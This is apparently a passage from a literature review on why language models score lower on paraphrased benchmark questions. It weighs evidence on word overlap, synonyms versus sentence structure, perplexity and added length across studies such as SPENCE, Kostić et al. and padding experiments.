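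SPENCE's age pattern depends mainly on BIRD, which came out in 2023. Lunardi and colleagues tested no benchmark that recent, so their result neither supports nor contradicts the pattern. MMLU was the newest of their six benchmarks, and most models still did better on its original questions than on the paraphrases.

### Overlap and length in metaphor tests

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested whether models understand metaphors and concluded that word overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does.

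The task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). For example, "The company released him after many years of service" implies "The company fired him after many years of service" but not "The company hired him after many years of service". Overlap here means the words that the hypothesis shares with the premise, not with an original question. It is high in four of the five datasets because their creators mostly wrote hypotheses by changing a few words of the premise. The fifth, Meta4XNLI, contains more natural sentences.

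Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri had Cohere's Command R+ rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally, and gave both versions to seven models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. With the prompt that worked best overall, accuracy was lower on the literal version in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, although it should have been higher if metaphors made the task harder. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, fell from 94.31% to 86.68% on IMPLI. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri call this prompt chain-of-thought, but it explained the task, gave two examples and asked for only "yes" or "no", so the models did not write out any reasoning.

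To explain the results, they compared dataset averages for one model, Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives the character edit distance from premise to hypothesis (higher means less overlap) and the length in tokens per sentence. Each cell gives the metaphorical version first and the literal version second.

| Dataset | Pairs | Accuracy | Edit distance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 613 | 95.43%, 88.58% | 6.07, 24.22 | 7.33, 8.10 |
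| IMPLI | 668 | 95.04%, 87.57% | 12.37, 35.21 | 9.10, 9.66 |
| FLUTE | 248 | 87.50%, 86.69% | 23.60, 37.20 | 8.74, 9.93 |
| Fig-QA | 2,188 | 85.24%, 80.57% | 27.31, 36.32 | 7.00, 7.58 |
| Meta4XNLI | 598 | 90.47%, 88.63% | 101.44, 108.42 | 16.02, 16.73 |

In every dataset, the literal version has less overlap, longer sentences and lower accuracy. The two datasets with the most overlap also have the highest accuracy. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri take both patterns as evidence that surface features influence performance.

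But the pattern across datasets holds only if Meta4XNLI is left out. Among the four datasets made by replacing words, the correlation between accuracy and edit distance on the metaphorical versions is −0.97. Including Meta4XNLI weakens it to −0.25, because that dataset has by far the least overlap but the third-highest accuracy. Its edit distance is large partly because its sentences are longer and have more characters to change.

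The evidence for length is weaker still. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and sentence length is 0.04. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest accuracy. FLUTE's sentences grew most in the literal version, by 1.2 tokens, but its accuracy fell least, by 0.8 points. The size of the drop correlates more strongly with the loss of word overlap, at 0.72, although five datasets are too few to rule out chance.

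The datasets also differ in their metaphors, their authors and how those authors wrote the wrong hypotheses, and five averages cannot separate the effect of overlap from these differences. A regression on the 4,315 individual pairs could provide much better evidence by testing whether the model fails more often on the pairs that lost the most overlap.

Results from the other models suggest that metaphor does matter. On Fig-QA, which has inventive comparisons such as "The girl had the flightiness of a sparrow", the four smallest models scored 1.5 to 7.3 points higher on the literal version, while the three largest scored 1.7 to 4.7 points lower. All seven were given the same sentences, with the same loss of word overlap and added length. Most likely, the smaller models had trouble with the metaphors and gained more from their removal than they lost from the other changes.

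The paraphrases also had faults. Qwen2.5-72B got 375 pairs right in the metaphorical version and wrong in the literal one. The overall accuracies imply that about 170 pairs changed the other way. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found lower overlap in the new errors, but also literal versions that still contained metaphors or had changed the correct answer. In one case, Command R+ turned "She was Channel's muse for seven years" into "She worked as a model for Channel for seven years". The hypothesis that she was Chanel's muse no longer followed, so the model's correct rejection of it was scored as an error. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri do not count the errors of each kind, so the share due to overlap is unknown.

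They had also chosen between two paraphrasing models partly by accuracy. In a first round with two of the smaller models, accuracy was about 3 points higher on Command R+'s paraphrases than on Mistral 7B's, and they discarded Mistral 7B's. The size of the literal drop therefore depends on the source of the paraphrases, as it did in SPENCE.

### Long questions

Comparing individual questions avoids having only a handful of data points. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, analysed 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question and labelled the question safe if no answer was a hallucination (plausible but false), borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were. They used a regression to relate this label to features of the original question.

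When Watson and colleagues analyzed all tasks together, longer questions appeared less risky. The coefficient for length was −0.212, so each one-unit increase in a rescaled measure of length multiplied the odds of a worse label by 0.81. But when they analyzed different kinds of task separately, risk rose sharply with length if the model had to answer in its own words, and stayed low at all lengths if it had to extract the answer from a passage.

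The mix of tasks could produce this contradiction, because the regression behind the coefficient did not adjust for dataset or task. Suppose that multiple-choice questions average 30 words and lead to errors 10% of the time, while open questions average 12 words and lead to errors 40% of the time. In the pooled data, longer questions would appear to lead to fewer errors, even if extra words made errors more likely within both groups.

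The coefficients for related measures of complexity also had opposite signs. Questions that a model had labelled as having complex clauses were riskier (odds ratio 1.76), but questions with more clauses were safer (0.77). Length, number of clauses and two measures of grammatical depth were closely correlated (up to 0.79), so their separate coefficients are hard to interpret.

With so many questions, even tiny correlations can be statistically significant. The correlation between risk and the use of superlatives was −0.012, too small to matter in practice, but its p-value was below 0.00001.

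Even a well-adjusted version of this analysis would identify risky questions rather than risky wordings, because a long question usually asks for something different from a short one. Watson and colleagues call the study "primarily observational" and treat its coefficients as associations.

Wahle compared changes in wording more directly and found correlations close to zero between task performance and changes in a prompt's length, word positions and vocabulary. This is some evidence against the idea that longer or more heavily reworded prompts generally do worse. But the near-zero correlations could still mask effects in particular tasks, as the pooled figure for length did in Watson and colleagues' data, or opposite effects of lengthening and shortening.

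### Long paraphrases

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, compared paraphrases that caused wrong answers with paraphrases that did not. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to paraphrase factual questions so that the meaning stayed the same but another model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered wrongly. A paraphrase earned a reward only if DeepSeek-V3 judged that it kept the original meaning. It earned more if it differed from the other candidates and if Qwen2.5-3B answered it wrongly. In the instructions, they suggested passives, nested clauses, double negatives and archaic language.

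They tested eight models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 40.1% of the questions incorrectly after a single paraphrase, and GPT-5 answered 9.9% incorrectly. These figures are not paraphrase drops, because the selection excludes questions that a model got wrong in the original wording but might have answered correctly when paraphrased.

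The paraphrases were generally longer than the originals. But when Yu and colleagues plotted word count and parse-tree depth for Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQuestions, the curves for failures and successes overlapped heavily. They concluded that the failures did not come simply from longer or more complex questions.

They then standardized the change in each feature from the original to the paraphrase and compared the averages of the two groups. A group average of 0.1 would mean that the group was a tenth of a standard deviation above the mean for all paraphrases. The failures were slightly longer and moderately more complex grammatically, and they turned verbs and adjectives into nouns less often. Yu and colleagues call these differences "small but systematic".

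A systematic difference between successful and failed paraphrases can still be almost useless for predicting failure. Suppose that successful paraphrases add 4.0 words on average and failed ones add 4.6, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 3 words in both groups. If both groups are normally distributed, the distributions overlap by 92%, and a randomly chosen failure would have added more words than a randomly chosen success only 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. A study with 800 failures and 1,200 successes would still detect the gap easily, because it would be more than four standard errors from zero.

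Length could still have contributed to the failures, even though the lengths were similar. If nearly all the paraphrases were long enough to cause errors, the comparison would include few short ones to show the difference. Comparing the paraphrases with the originals cannot settle this either. Yu and colleagues kept only questions whose originals the model had answered correctly, so the model would appear to do better on the originals whatever caused the failures.

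Differences between questions could also hide an effect of length. If the model could answer some questions in any wording, and the generator happened to write longer paraphrases of those questions, length would look less harmful than it was. Comparing paraphrases of the same question would solve this, and the data seem suited to it. Given five paraphrases of each question, Qwen2.5-3B failed on at least one for 86.7% of questions. That figure would have been about 40% if the same questions had failed in every wording, and 92% if each paraphrase had an independent 40.1% chance of failure. Most questions therefore probably had both failures and successes to compare.

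The surface features named in the analysis are the number of words, average word length, the depth of the grammatical tree and the proportion of nouns. None of them measures word overlap with the original question, so the analysis does not rule out overlap as an explanation.

Yu and colleagues found a clearer difference when they combined each question with the model's answer and measured how far the model's internal representation of this combined text was from that of the original. Failures were further away, but this is partly because the measure includes the answer, and a failure by definition has a different answer from the original.

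Paraphrases caused many failures even without the special training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, paraphrases from the trained generator caused Qwen2.5-7B to fail on 45.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from the same instructions, without the training, caused Qwen2.5-7B to fail on 50.8%. The instructions asked for confusing styles, which may explain much of the effect.

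### Perplexity

Another possible explanation is that models do worse on paraphrases because the new wording is less predictable. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice between ten equally likely tokens. Rare words and unusual structures raise perplexity, so perplexity could explain effects that seem to come from either. If predictability caused the drop in accuracy, a paraphrase more natural than its original should improve accuracy, no matter how few words they share.

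Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, tested perplexity on logic puzzles. They filled 24 argument patterns with 1,000 pairs of everyday statements, such as "Jane is watching a show" and "John is reading a book", and asked ten models whether the conclusion followed. They scored each answer by dividing the probability the model assigned to the correct word, "yes" or "no", by the total probability it assigned to both words.

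For the valid arguments, a mixed-effects regression related this score to perplexity, the argument's pattern, and whether the statements were about what is, may be or must be the case. Higher perplexity went with lower scores in all ten models, and the relationship was statistically significant. But the correlation was only −0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in scores.

The puzzles varied little in perplexity, which may have contributed to this low figure. They came from templates, and for one of the models, Mistral 7B, their perplexity averaged 9.8 with a standard deviation of 2.5. Wang and Shi also ran a controlled experiment with invented words, as in "Neva is balaring a montery". The invented words raised average perplexity from about 10 to about 30 without changing the logic, but the average score stayed about the same for many patterns.

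The form of the argument mattered more. In the puzzles' logic, "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" is equivalent to "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book". Llama 3 70B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.61 with the "or" version. With the "if" version, the average was 0.77 when the next sentence denied that Jane was watching a show, and 0.52 when it denied that John was reading a book. These results show how much an equivalent wording can raise or lower the difficulty of a problem, although the puzzles were not a paraphrase test.

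Other studies have found a closer link with perplexity. Wang and Shi cite Gonen and colleagues (2023) and McCoy and colleagues (2024), who found that models did better on more probable text, but they also cite studies of program writing that found little correlation between probability and performance. They suggest that low probability has too many possible causes to be a consistent guide to difficulty. A text may be improbable because it is ungrammatical, out of context, odd in meaning or simply rare, and these need not be equally hard for a model.

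Perplexity has one advantage over overlap and length in paraphrase tests, which is that its value for the same paraphrase depends on the model. If two models with similar accuracy on the original questions differ on a paraphrase, a difference in perplexity might explain why, but the paraphrase's length alone cannot.

Like overlap, perplexity is a poor variable to adjust for when the suspected cause is memorisation, because a question the model has memorised will usually have very low perplexity. A more informative test would be whether perplexity rises more from original to paraphrase for questions in the training data than for similar questions outside it.

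## Experiments that change words or sentence structure separately

In an experiment, unlike an observational study, the researcher changes one feature of a question, such as its vocabulary, and keeps everything else the same as far as the language allows. The largest experiment of this kind found that new words reduce language models' performance more than new sentence structure does. Safarzadeh and colleagues concluded the opposite about database questions, but they never changed structure on its own.

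### Why deliberate changes give stronger evidence

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the weaker design. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each grading prompt, then identified six features that differed between versions, such as the grammar of the instructions and whether the prompt gave the model a role. They report that no feature consistently went with better agreement between models. But one version could have several of these features at once, so a helpful feature could have hidden the effect of a harmful one.

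In an experiment, the researcher decides which features occur together. The most informative design has four versions of every question, as in this invented example:

| | Original structure | New structure |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 80% | 78% |
| New words | 74% | 64% |

Changing only the words lowers the score by 6 points, and changing only the sentence structure lowers it by 2. Changing both lowers it by 16, which is 8 more than the sum of the separate losses. A researcher who tested only the separate changes would conclude that structure hardly matters, but testing only the combination would not show which change lowered the score.

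Changes to words and changes to sentence structure cannot be fully separated, because grammar and vocabulary depend on each other. Making a sentence passive adds words, and replacing "sold" with "bought" forces the buyer and the seller to change places. Wahle counts the changes of each type in a set of paraphrases and classes 950 of them as both lexical and syntactic. Most of these replace a single word with a phrase, or a phrase with a single word.

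A synonym may also be rarer than the original word, so that the model has seen it less often, or it may differ slightly in meaning. Either difference, rather than the loss of the original word, could cause a drop in accuracy. Choosing synonyms that are about as common as the words they replace rules out rarity as the cause, but not a change in meaning.

### Synonyms against grammatical changes

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters on three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. In SQuAD, models find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and in AMEGA they write free-form answers about medical cases. The researchers used all of MMLU and AMEGA and a sample of 1,000 SQuAD questions, and they turned off random sampling in the models' output.

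For the lexical version, they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning and any specialist terms. For SQuAD passages, the model also had to leave the answer unchanged.

For the syntactic version, a program analysed the grammar of each sentence and listed which of eight changes could apply to it. These included switching between active and passive, moving a question word, and switching between "gave him the book" and "gave the book to him". The program picked one of the applicable changes at random, and Llama 3.3 70B made it, changing only the main clause.

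In one MMLU question about an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the lexical version replaces "idea" with "concept", "imperative" with "crucial", and three other words. The syntactic version makes both sentences passive, so the second becomes "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" The lexical version is the same length as the original and has a Jaccard similarity of 0.62 to it. The syntactic version is four words longer and has a similarity of 0.80.

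Both kinds of change lowered average scores on every benchmark:

| Benchmark and measure | Loss from new words | Loss from new structure | Models with a significant loss (words, structure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 22, 19 |
| SQuAD, exact answers | 4.2 points | 2.7 points | 21, 17 |
| SQuAD, F1 (partial credit for shared words) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | not marked |
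| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 9, 5 |

New sentence structure raised scores in only 6 of the 69 combinations of model and benchmark, and none of these gains was statistically significant. Kostić and colleagues describe the effects of new structure as mixed, with occasional improvements, but "smaller" describes them better than "mixed". Their claim that new words do substantial, significant harm across nearly all models and tasks is also too strong for AMEGA. Every model scored lower there with new words, but the loss was not significant for 14 of the 23.

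### What the significance tests show

For each model, Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores questions whose result stays the same. If b answers change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Whether a loss is statistically significant depends strongly on the number of questions. A loss of 1.64 points on MMLU's 15,858 questions means 260 fewer correct answers. If 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong and 740 changed the other way, the statistic would be about 39, far above the 10.8 needed for p < 0.001. The same rates of change on 1,000 SQuAD questions would give about 2.4, which is not significant at p < 0.05. The size of a loss is therefore a better basis for comparing benchmarks than its significance.

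The 22 significant losses on MMLU are also not independent, because all the models answered the same rewritten questions. If a synonym made an answer option wrong or unclear, every model could have lost a point. A second set of synonyms, preferably from a different model, would show how much the result depends on the ones Llama 3.3 70B generated.

The lexical version could hurt performance in more ways because it also changed the answer options. In the Maslow question, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A model that can explain the theory correctly could still be less likely to choose the new option. The syntactic version left the options unchanged because a short noun phrase has no main clause to rearrange.

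Some questions may also have had no suitable grammatical change. If half of the MMLU questions stayed the same but still counted in the average, the loss on the other half would be about 3.3 points. The syntactic changes would be as harmful per changed question as the synonyms only if they had reached about a fifth of the questions. The imbalance probably explains some of the gap on MMLU, but not all of it.

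### Rankings and model size

Changing the words or the sentence structure hardly affected the ranking of models on MMLU. Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was 0.98 when the words changed and 0.99 when the structure changed. On AMEGA, the values were 0.89 and 0.87.

On SQuAD, changing the words lowered scores more than changing the sentence structure did, but changing the structure altered the ranking of models more (a tau of 0.87, against 0.93 for words). A tau of 0.87 means that 6% to 7% of the 253 pairs of models switched order. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, rose from 14th to 9th. A change that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves the ranking intact, so the average loss is a poor guide to how much the ranking will change.

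Kostić and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less robust on MMLU, because the loss in accuracy from new words rose with model size (a correlation of 0.84). However, the smallest models could lose little accuracy because they were already close to chance. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters lost 2.7, 5.7, 8.7 and 9.5 points, but each model's loss was between 18% and 20% of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, that share fell from 24% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 16% for the largest. By this measure, larger models were no more fragile than smaller ones. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose fewer points.

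### Why SPENCE points to structure

Safarzadeh and colleagues attributed the decline in SPENCE to sentence structure, but Kostić and colleagues found that changing structure was less harmful than changing words on all three of their benchmarks. This difference has several possible explanations.

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B. On MMLU, these three models lost 9.3 to 9.7 points when the words changed and 1.6 to 2.4 points when the sentence structure changed, close to the results for other models of similar accuracy.

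The size of the changes is a better explanation. Kostić and colleagues changed one main clause at a time and kept nearly all the words. Safarzadeh and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new question, and the overlap groups in their analysis go no higher than a Jaccard similarity of 0.4, half that of the passive Maslow question. Their closest paraphrases lowered accuracy little or not at all on SParC and CoSQL, which is consistent with small changes having small effects. On Spider, however, accuracy was already lower at rank 1.

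The SPENCE paraphrases also combine both kinds of change. Safarzadeh and colleagues asked GPT-5 for questions that "vary in phrasing, structure, and wording", so every paraphrase was meant to have both new words and new structure, as in the bottom-right cell of the four-version design. If the two changes do more damage in combination, as in the invented example, structure could matter a great deal in SPENCE and very little in the experiment by Kostić and colleagues.

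Overlap with the source text also differed. In SPENCE, GPT-5 wrote its questions from the schema and the correct query. This would have prevented many of the most damaging synonyms, so sentence structure would account for more of the remaining loss. Kostić and colleagues told their model to keep specialist terms but let it replace other words throughout the question, the answer options and the passage.

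However, lost overlap with a passage cannot explain their main result, because new words did the most harm on MMLU, whose questions need no passage. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage, new words and new structure had more similar effects. New structure hurt two of the smallest models, Gemma 3 270M and Gemma 3 1B, more than new words did.

The task probably matters too. In text-to-SQL, a small difference in phrasing can change which operation a model uses, and one missing operation makes the whole query wrong. In multiple choice, a model can misinterpret part of a question and still choose the right option. But the task cannot fully explain the results either, because scores on BIRD, which is also a text-to-SQL benchmark, barely changed.

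The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because one compares new words with new structure and the other compares smaller and larger combinations of both. The evidence that new words do more harm than a single grammatical change is fairly strong for MMLU and weaker for the other two benchmarks. The evidence that structure alone causes the decline on Spider is weak.

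Applying the four-version design to Spider and BIRD could settle the question. The version with only new sentence structure, which neither study tested, would keep every content word, including "distinct" and the column names. If structure causes the decline, accuracy on that version of Spider should fall, and fall further with more grammatical changes.

### Synonyms for table and column names

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Synonym Substitution*, tested schema linking directly. In Spider questions, they replaced words that matched the schema with synonyms chosen by hand. The accuracy of the models of the time fell sharply on the resulting dataset, Spider-Syn. Spider-Realistic, also from 2021, removes explicit mentions of column names from Spider questions.

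These experiments are designed to test the link between the question and the schema, but they also make the question less similar to the original and to any memorised copy of it, so they cannot isolate the effect of that link.

Changing the schema instead of the question avoids this problem. *TrustDABench* (2026), a table-analysis benchmark, leaves the question and the data unchanged and has a model rename the columns. At least one renamed column must be needed to answer the question. The new name must have the same meaning, unit and level of detail, and it must match the question's wording less closely than another column does. If no natural synonym exists, the model must reject the item.

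In the singers database, for example, a researcher could rename the "Country" column "Nation". The question would stay the same, so neither its overlap with the original question nor its length could explain a new error. The remaining possible causes would be the lost match between the question and the column name, and anything unusual about the new name.

A model trained on the Spider database might still write "Country" from memory, and the query would fail because that column no longer exists. Counting the queries that use an old column name would show how often this happens. Using a new database would avoid the problem.

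Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, kept the questions and data fixed and changed how the schema was organised. For a database about a social network, they created ten schemas that held the same information. For example, one has a separate table for streamers, while another puts every user in a single accounts table with a column for account type. Four leading models often wrote queries that returned very different answers under different schemas. Giving the models a description of the underlying design helped somewhat.

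This experiment rules out the question's wording as a cause, since every model received the same questions. It doesn't isolate word overlap with the schema, because reorganising a schema also changes how hard the query is to write. A question about streamers might need a simple filter under one schema and several joins between tables under another. The word "streamer" also moves from a table name to a value in a column. Kanchinadam and colleagues compared query results from different schemas with each other, so the figures they summarise describe consistency rather than a loss of accuracy.

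Recent results on schema synonyms alone are scarce. Some of the altered questions in Dr.Spider use synonyms for column names, but the average loss in *VCoT-SQL* also covers questions altered in other ways.

### Synonyms and word order in search

Overlap with the source text is easier to see in search, because some search methods work by matching words. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (Penha, Câmara and Hauff, 2022) changed queries in ten automatic ways and tested seven methods of ranking documents. One was BM25, a long-established formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. Five others, including ones based on the language models BERT and T5, reordered BM25's top 100 results.

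They measured effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The table shows part of their results for 43 queries from a standard test set:

| Change to the query | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Two words trade places | 0.480 | 0.635 | 0.697 |
| No common function words | 0.478 | 0.639 | 0.687 |
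| Paraphrase from a model trained on pairs of questions | 0.472 | 0.640 | 0.705 |
| One synonym, from word embeddings | 0.353 | 0.472 | 0.560 |
| One synonym, from the WordNet dictionary | 0.349 | 0.447 | 0.545 |
| Two neighbouring letters trade places | 0.275 | 0.416 | 0.495 |

Changing the word order had almost no effect. This was inevitable for BM25, whose formula ignores order, but BERT and T5 receive word order as part of their input. Replacing a single word with a synonym lowered effectiveness by 20% to 31% for the three methods in the table. The queries averaged only 5.5 words, so one replacement changed nearly a fifth of a typical query.

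Penha and colleagues replaced every variant they judged invalid with the original query. Many synonym variants were invalid, and only 16 of the 43 from WordNet remained. The averages for synonyms therefore likely understate the damage a valid synonym does, although the estimate is imprecise with so few queries.

Across all ten kinds of change, effectiveness fell by about 20% on average, both on these 43 queries and on 200 longer ones. Three of the kinds were spelling errors, which did the most harm. Without them, the average loss on the 43 queries, calculated from the published scores, is between 13% and 14%, so the 20% figure is too high an estimate for paraphrases alone.

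Penha and colleagues then gave BM25 the original query and gave the changed query only to the reordering models. The average loss fell from about 20% to about 9%, so more than half of it came from the first stage, where a word missing from the query can keep a relevant document off the list before it reaches BERT or T5. The remaining loss of about 9% came from the language models, which were also sensitive to the changes.

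They also considered whether the loss was an artefact of scoring. Human assessors had judged only some of the documents, and the score counts unjudged documents as irrelevant. Effectiveness would therefore have appeared to fall if the changed queries had retrieved more unjudged documents, even useful ones. But the number of judged documents in the top ten rose by 4.3% on the shorter queries and 0.4% on the longer ones.

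These results agree with Kostić and colleagues' finding that changing words matters more than changing their order. The comparison is loose, because swapping two words in a short query, as in "medical is durable what equipment", makes it ungrammatical instead of giving it another valid structure.

*Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models* (Hagen, Scells and Potthast, 2024) repeated the study with newer models, some of them much larger. The newer models had the same weakness to a lesser extent. The 2026 test of product recommendations by Jack and colleagues measured how much the answers changed but not whether they became worse.

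### Many shared words but a different meaning

Two datasets from 2019 contain pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen created one of them, HANS, to test natural language inference. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. BERT and other models of the time often wrongly labeled such pairs as entailment.

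PAWS, by Zhang, Baldridge and He, contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which have a Jaccard similarity of 1. Models trained on earlier paraphrase datasets scored below 40% accuracy on PAWS. In those datasets, pairs with many shared words were usually paraphrases, so a model could do well by relying on overlap without learning to use word order. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy to about 85%.

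Both datasets show that a model can depend on overlap between two texts it reads together. They are therefore more relevant to overlap between a question and its source text than to overlap between a paraphrase and its original. For example, a model could pick a sentence or column from the source because it shares words with the question.

Later models seem to rely less on this shortcut. In Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's metaphor tests, Qwen2.5-72B scored about 95% on inference pairs that differed by only six characters on average. A model that answered "yes" whenever two sentences looked alike could reach that score only if "yes" were nearly always correct. Qwen2.5-72B was less accurate on the literal versions, though, so overlap may still have helped it.

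## Experiments that change only length

Adding thousands of irrelevant tokens to a prompt can lower a model's accuracy, sometimes severely. A typical paraphrase adds only a few words, and there is little evidence that this much extra length lowers accuracy by itself.

### Three designs

In a padding experiment, the researcher adds irrelevant text, such as essays, random letters or blank spaces. The question and the information needed to answer it stay the same, so a change of meaning cannot explain a fall in accuracy. But padding can lower accuracy for reasons other than length, for example by distracting the model or separating facts that it has to combine.

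Another design compares concise and verbose versions of the same request. This is closer to paraphrasing, but the verbose version also has different words and grammar. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) applies this design to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In ordinary samples from one small model, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.25) because the model wrote more on its harder attempts. The relationship fell to about zero when the comparison was between long and short versions of the same reasoning plan. Long questions may similarly appear to lower accuracy because they often ask for more.

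A length-matched control adds as many words as the version under test but leaves out the feature of interest. Suppose a 20-word instruction lowers accuracy by 5 points, and 20 words that only repeat the question lower it by 1. The content of the instruction then accounts for about 4 of the 5 points.

### Padding with irrelevant text

For *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. One question gives the ages of Samantha and Julian relative to Julie, and the model must work out whether Samantha is younger than Julian. They expanded each fact into a paragraph, which made the shortest prompts about 250 tokens long, and then added text to reach 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

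Average accuracy across GPT-4 and four other models of the time fell from 92% at the shortest length to 68% at 3,000 tokens. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over chance. Accuracy also fell when the padding consisted only of copies of the two relevant paragraphs, although GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lost less that way. Distraction by irrelevant text therefore explains only part of the loss. Another part came from answers that were neither "true" nor "false", which were more common with long prompts and counted as errors.

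Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove all distraction. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the information and the question, then masked those tokens so that the model could not read them. The long prompt then differed from the short one only in the distance between the information and the question. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

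| Task | No padding | 3,750 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 86.0% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 84.4% | 66.5% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.8% | 51.5% | 41.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 51.8% | 7.3% |

With essays as padding, the model could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 points. Accuracy also fell when the relevant information was moved next to the question. With 30,000 blank spaces in front of both, Llama lost up to 20 points.

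Scores fell less for larger models. With 30,000 blank spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o's score fell by 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

More recent models can keep almost the same average accuracy while many of their individual answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words made from random letters in front of questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without padding and 20 times with it, using each of ten padding blocks twice.

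For each question i, Δᵢ is the accuracy with padding minus the accuracy without it. The average of Δᵢ is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also calculated instability, which is the average of |Δᵢ|, so that gains and losses do not cancel out. A third measure is the average drop in accuracy among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Random sampling alone would make instability and this third measure positive, so the researchers estimated its effect from the unpadded runs and subtracted it.

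The table gives their results for five of the eight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every column of numbers after the first is in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without padding | Change | Instability | Loss on worst-affected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
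| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but it lost about 2 points on some questions and gained about 2 points on others. The true sensitivity may be greater, because Δᵢ averages over ten blocks of padding. If one block helped with a question and another hurt, their effects cancelled out before instability was calculated.

The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so padding does not simply expose a set of questions that are fragile for every model. Reasoning step by step made answers steadier, reducing GPT-4.1's instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

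Long inputs can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems when the prompt contained other material, and performance losses of 9% to 15% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. But shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy much. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, padding shortened GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning by a fifth at its highest setting, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

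### From thousands of tokens to three

The SQL2NL paraphrases of Spider questions were 2.6 tokens longer than the originals on average, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 10.2 points on them. Estimating how much of that loss came from length requires an assumption about how harm grows with length. The results of Levy and colleagues give very different estimates depending on the assumption:

- If every added token does equal harm, a loss of 24 points over 2,750 tokens is about 0.009 points per token. The extra 2.6 tokens would cost 0.02 points.
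- If every doubling of length does equal harm, growing from 250 to 3,000 tokens costs 6.7 points per doubling. Lengthening a question by 21% would cost 1.8 points.
- If the same rule applies to the whole prompt, and the prompt has 500 tokens including the schema, the extra 2.6 tokens would cost 0.05 points.

All three estimates are far below 10 points, but the largest is about 80 times the smallest. The padding results cannot show which estimate is right, because even the shortest prompts were about 20 times as long as a typical Spider question.

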